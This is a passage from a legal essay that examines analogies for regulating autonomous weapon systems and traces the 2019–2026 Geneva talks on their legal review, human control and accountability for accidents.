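A comparison can misstate a trait and still be useful. Any two things differ in some way, and on Crootof's own account a difference matters only if the rule at issue depends on it. For example, an enemy's ability to hack a system has no bearing on whether its bullets cause unnecessary suffering. Her general finding about independence therefore cannot establish the need for new law. Establishing that need requires examining particular questions, such as how to review a system that keeps learning or how closely people must supervise an attack.

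The animal comparison, which Crootof rates highest, hardly fails as a comparison. It is unhelpful mainly because states have written almost no law about animals in war. If they had adopted a detailed treaty on war dogs in 1949, several of her questions might already have answers. Crootof and Ard come close to conceding this in a footnote, where they write that some of the comparisons falsely exaggerate or downplay a trait, while others rest on reasons that do not transfer or are not useful in law. That is more accurate than the 2018 claim that all of them misrepresent legally salient traits.

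Accidents raise a different problem. A war crime requires intent or recklessness whatever the weapon, and in *War Torts* Crootof calls this "a feature, not a bug" of international criminal law. The weapon analogy therefore does settle the hospital case, because without intent or recklessness nobody is guilty. There are good reasons to dislike that answer, but they are objections to the rule, which a better analogy would not change.

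Crootof's own remedy also relies on analogy, since she argues for strict liability by likening autonomous weapon systems to dangerous animals, defective products and ultra-hazardous activities.

The best reply is that analogy can guide people writing new law even where it cannot extend existing law. A treaty negotiator who borrows strict liability from tort law claims only that it would work well, not that it already binds the state, so the analogy can be much looser than one a military lawyer uses to extend an existing rule. Crootof and Ard accept this use, observing that lawmakers rely on analogies to judge how well different kinds of regulation are likely to work.

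This keeps the proposal consistent, though it is hard to reconcile with the 2018 article's talk of escaping the "confines" of analogies. Lawmakers can also choose a bad analogy. Crootof and Ard describe how treaties of 1930 and 1936 required submarines, like surface warships, to secure the safety of a merchant ship's passengers and crew before sinking it. A small submarine has no room for them, and navies widely ignored the rule in the Second World War.

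### The later method

The submarine example belongs to a general method that Crootof and Ard designed for any technology. A lawyer first identifies the uncertainty that the technology raises, which may be about whether a rule applies (application uncertainty), whether the rule still does what it should (normative uncertainty), or which institution ought to decide (institutional uncertainty). The lawyer then chooses between a permissive approach, which means waiting to see what happens, and a precautionary one. This choice affects whether the people who profit from the technology or the people it harms will have to campaign for a change in the law. Finally, the lawyer picks a response, which may be to stretch existing law, write new law or rethink the whole system of regulation.

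The questions in the 2018 article fall into the same categories. Whether the duty of distinction falls on the machine or its commander is an application uncertainty, and analogy can help with it. The hospital case is a normative uncertainty, because the law gives an answer but that answer may not be acceptable. Crootof's wish to move the negotiations to another forum was about institutions.

The 2021 article keeps much of what she had written about analogies, including the idea of legal salience, the "driverless car" example and the warning that every analogy leaves something out. It rejects the suggestion that lawyers should stop using analogies, but asks anyone who relies on one to consider alternatives, admit its limits and re-examine it regularly. It also explains more fully how salience depends on the rule. A wagon and a car both have four wheels, which might matter to a statute on axles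 but is irrelevant to one on speed limits.

The larger change concerns the finding that no analogy fits. Crootof and Ard point out that asking which analogy to use makes it seem that some existing law must apply, while asking whether any analogy is suitable makes new law seem necessary. Autonomous weapon systems are one of their examples. The systems resemble ordinary weapons when the issue is how armed forces may use them, so the law of weapons can govern that use, but when the issue is who is liable for accidents, they are more like child soldiers or animals, which international criminal law does not hold liable, and this leaves a gap in the law. They mention that one of them has argued for new law to fill it. But they add that people can present the same technology either way, and will often choose the framing that suits the policy they want. By that reasoning, Crootof's 2018 conclusion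 depends partly on how she framed the question.

After their handbook chapter, *Legal responses to techlaw uncertainties* (2024), Ard and Crootof turned the method into a free coursebook, *Technology Law* (Crootof and Ard, 2026). In *A new framework for understanding technology law* (2026), the University of Richmond's September announcement of the book's publication, Crootof listed whether analogy can stretch old law among the questions that different technologies keep raising. In an October 2025 draft of the first chapter, she and Ard exclude the question "What is new?" from their method. They argue that it draws attention to the cases where law falls short, although the legal system absorbs most inventions easily, just as the latest Honda Civic is subject to the same speed limits as last year's.

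In 2018, by contrast, Crootof faulted the weapon and combatant comparisons largely for misrepresenting what is "fundamentally new" about autonomous weapon systems. Someone who applied the coursebook's method to the hospital would have less reason to start with the machine and could start with the uncompensated victims. They would soon have to ask why people hit by an ordinary stray missile should also get nothing. Crootof raised that question at the end of *War Torts*, where she suggested that negligence might be a better standard for other weapons and left the rest for future work.

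## What became of the paper's demands, 2019 to 2026

By December 2026, states had agreed on a non-binding text about the legal review of autonomous weapon systems and human control over them. They had done almost nothing about compensating the victims of accidents.

The text comes from the GGE on LAWS, a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems that meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty's members decided to set up the group in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they told it to work out the elements of an "instrument" by consensus, without settling whether that would be a treaty. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft, and the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is the version of 18 December 2025. The experts adopted their final report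 on 4 September 2026, after some late cuts. The December draft shows in detail which rules states were considering, but not always which ones they accepted.

### Legal review

The main US policy on autonomy in weapon systems is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. The department reissued it in January 2023, and Sari (2026) still cites that version in a working paper on how these weapons select targets. Under the directive, a system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further input, even if an operator is watching and can override it. Crootof had likewise classified the Aegis system by what it can do rather than by the mode in which a crew runs it.

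The directive also requires new testing and evaluation when a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning. Engineers have to check that the system has kept its safety features and still works as intended. This partly addresses the problem of in-field learning, but only for one country, and a system can be reliable without being lawful. For example, a system that has become better at finding vehicles may work as intended but be used in places for which no lawyer has reviewed it.

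The December draft deals with changes more directly. States should review any development or modification that significantly affects how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or the effects they expect the system to have. New recognition software would presumably need a review. States should also ensure that a system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

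Crootof had suggested banning learning in the functions that select and attack targets. The draft is probably narrower. It does not define mission parameters, but if the term means things like the permitted targets, area and duration, a system could keep learning what a tank looks like while in the field. The rule on modifications might cover a large change. But a system that learns a little every day may never make one significant change, and the draft sets no interval for repeat legal reviews.

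In den Bosch tried to make the wording more precise. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the meeting on 3 September, records him explaining that he now used "material" throughout because words such as "substantially" were ambiguous. "Material" does not seem much clearer without a test for applying it. He also softened a duty to ensure that people understand a system's capabilities and limits, reasoning that understanding is difficult to ensure. States would instead ensure that people *can* understand them.

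None of this amounts to an international standard. The draft recommends realistic simulations, much as the Defense Science Board did in 2016, but does not say how well a weapon must perform to pass, and states would share their review practices only voluntarily. Its section on review lists what states "should" do "in addition to their legal obligations". In March, the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked the experts to delete that phrase so that the section could become the basis for legal rules, pointing out that Article 36 already makes reviews a legal obligation.

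The adopted report may do more to change what lawyers review. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". The legal scholar Aurel Sari illustrates the difference in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) with a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The older wording would have excluded the station because the battery can fire without the data. The new wording might include it, although in den Bosch told delegates that the meaning had not changed.

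Sari's more important case is a network in which the sensor that finds a target, the software that confirms it and the weapon that attacks it may change from one engagement to the next. Equipment that is not a weapon might then need review under Article 36 because it could contribute to an attack, and Sari finds it unclear whether states intended this. Crootof had worried about such a network in 2018. The new wording covers the whole network as a weapon, but reviewers cannot list its parts in advance. On malware, the new wording is narrower than Crootof's definition, since it would probably exclude a program like Stuxnet, which killed nobody.

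### Accountability

Scholars did most of the work on accountability, and they disagreed about whether autonomous weapons create a special problem. In 2023 Kevin Jon Heller argued in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics compare the machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and reliably does what he means to do. Heller, a professor in Copenhagen who also advises the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, cites decades of psychological research showing that bias, strong emotion and physical limits distort people's judgement, especially in combat. He thinks machines will eventually comply with international humanitarian law better than soldiers do.

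By then, autonomous weapons were no longer used only to defend ships. Heller reports that armed forces had used weapons with a fully autonomous mode in attacks in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, and that both sides in Ukraine had drones with such a mode. Heller adds in a footnote that it is unclear whether the drones in Ukraine ever worked fully autonomously, because a person normally supervises them.

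Heller also accuses critics of anthropomorphizing the weapons when they object to a machine "deciding" to kill. In his view, the machine only carries out its programming, so the decision belongs to whoever determined which kinds of people and objects it would attack. This account fits Israel's radar-hunting Harpy well, but it is less convincing for a machine that has learned from data what a fighter looks like, because nobody wrote that rule down. Heller could still trace the decision to the people who chose to build and deploy the machine, but that would not show that they foresaw the result, and war crimes depend on intent or recklessness.

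On criminal liability, Heller argues that a soldier who kills civilians by mistake commits no crime either. He concludes that accountability gaps from autonomous weapons matter only if they are "larger than the ones that currently exist when states use only human soldiers". Crootof had said something similar on Tech Refactored, but she took it as a reason to compensate victims, while Heller took it as a reason not to single out the machines. Both can be right, because victims can still lack redress even if autonomous weapons don't widen the gap.

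Marta Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replied that nobody can compare the two gaps cleanly because armed forces mostly combine people and machines. Britain called this the "default approach" in a 2022 strategy. Programmers set the basic parameters, other workers label the training data, and software then proposes targets by matching sensor data against stored profiles. An officer chooses among the proposals, which influence what he notices and how fast he acts. If the strike hits the wrong building, several linked human and technical errors may have caused it.

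Bo also doubts the claim that machines are more accurate. States have not agreed on how many errors are tolerable or even on what accuracy means. A system may be good at recognizing the things it should attack but bad at recognizing the things it should not.

Bo concedes that a gap already exists but does not accept that it is inevitable, and she wants to rethink the main pillars of the law on war crimes to cover errors of the whole "socio-technical system". That goes further than Crootof, who wanted to leave the definition of a war crime alone. Comparing an autonomous weapon to a soldier, a child or a dog assumes that there is one actor to compare, and Bo drops that assumption. If Crootof's hospital was destroyed because of a mislabelled photograph, a confusing screen and a commander in a hurry, Bo's approach would help investigators explain what happened. It would not by itself make anyone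 guilty, since each person may have made only a small mistake. It fits more easily with making the state pay, because the state employs or hires nearly everyone involved.

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, return to an analogy that Crootof had rejected. They propose that courts treat an AI system as a "digital subordinate", so that a commander answers for it under command responsibility much as for a soldier. Developers, procurement officers and operators could count as commanders too. Their idea of "digital co-perpetrators" would also make people liable for knowingly relying on AI in ways that made unlawful outcomes more likely. They prefer these approaches to strict liability and think judges could apply them by adapting existing doctrines.

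Their case study concerns Lavender and Gospel, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza to help select targets. These are not autonomous weapons in the usual sense, because people keep the final say. Scharf and Bazzy argue that this control can be an illusion, because operators under time pressure tend to accept what a computer recommends (automation bias). Crootof would probably agree, since she has held that approval counts only if the person has time to judge the target. But where a person does approve each strike, there is already a human subordinate, and a court can ask what that person and the commander knew. The analogy is weakest for a machine that attacks alone, which is the case where it would matter most.

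Command responsibility presupposes a subordinate's crime, so to apply it to autonomous weapons, courts would have to drop this condition or pretend that the machine had met it. They would also have to decide what it means to punish a program. Preventing its "crimes" makes more sense, since a commander can withdraw a system after a bad strike. A procurement officer usually can't, and treating him as a commander would depart far from the doctrine's requirement of effective control. The Rome Statute also forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. Command responsibility is a form of liability, not a crime, but defence lawyers would surely invoke the rule anyway.

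Crootof's objection to punishing commanders for what they cannot foresee does not defeat the whole proposal. An officer who keeps using software after it has repeatedly mistaken shelters for weapons stores has been warned, and there is a good case for trying him. The hospital case is different because the system had a good record. If knowing that the system would sometimes be wrong is enough for liability, the commander is liable for every accident, since he knows that about every weapon he has. If liability requires him to have known more than that, he goes free and the gap remains. Without a baseline, it is unclear which of these Scharf and Bazzy's standard of making unlawful outcomes "more likely" requires.

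Crootof designed her scheme of strict state liability to work alongside criminal law, so courts could both try commanders and make states pay. She had predicted that without such liability, courts would stretch criminal law, which is roughly what Scharf and Bazzy now recommend.

States offered victims nothing new. The December draft affirms that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and would have states train their personnel, keep weapons under a responsible chain of human command and investigate incidents that may involve violations. It contains no duty to compensate, so an investigation of the hospital could end with a finding that nobody broke the law and with no payment to the victims.

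### Human control and the Geneva talks

In 2019 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed eleven nonbinding guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Some affirm that international humanitarian law applies in full and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Another is that policy measures should not anthropomorphize these systems. That principle concerns policymakers more than judges, but calling an autonomous weapon a "digital subordinate" is hard to reconcile with it.

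Under the December draft, international humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". This resolves the conflict in Crootof's central example, because the duty to distinguish belongs to the people who use the system.

They still have to be able to fulfil it when they are far from the target. The draft would prohibit using a system if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires, and it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should achieve this by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a system can make on its own. They should also be able to switch it off in time, or build it to disable or destroy itself, and they should keep systems within a defined perimeter and restrict them to military objects. Read literally, this last measure would exclude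 a machine sent into a town to look for fighters, where distinction is hardest, though the draft says only that states should adopt it.

It is disputed whether any of this is new law. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that the chair moved human judgement and control from the section on existing law to the one on obligations specific to these weapons, which would suggest an addition to the law. But Türkiye said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing law and that nobody should read them as requiring constant direct control. Heller had gone further in 2023 and proposed replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification", a name that suggests a shift in attention from supervising attacks to approving the machine.

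The final week of talks weakened the text. In den Bosch deleted a paragraph under which states would have refrained from making, acquiring or transferring systems that they could not use lawfully. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would water down duties that states already had. France and Portugal pointed out that the text was not a treaty. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. In den Bosch still called the result "monumental", and his summary shows that the report kept rules on human judgement and control, risk reduction and responsibility. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with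 Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the experts' progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

These texts treat autonomous weapon systems almost entirely as weapons. The December draft restates the ordinary bans on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or are inherently indiscriminate, and it places the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution on the people who use the systems. The training it mentions is for soldiers, so that they understand the system. The added measures mostly concern independence and unpredictability, the traits that Crootof thought the comparison with weapons played down. States kept the analogy and wrote extra rules where it was weak. They did so inside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a forum she had once considered misleading for this technology.

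States next had to decide whether to turn the elements into law. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a proposal from Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, for fifteen days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, leading to a draft protocol. A UN resolution on the subject won the votes of 163 countries on 29 October. But Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of control. In *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), the German parliament's research service judged on 6 November that a binding protocol was unlikely because the United States and Russia opposed one.

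The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and did not agree to negotiate a protocol. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the conference decided on 20 November that the group of experts would keep drafting rules until 2028 and would recommend whether the rules should be legally binding. The group works by consensus, so any member can block a recommendation for a treaty.
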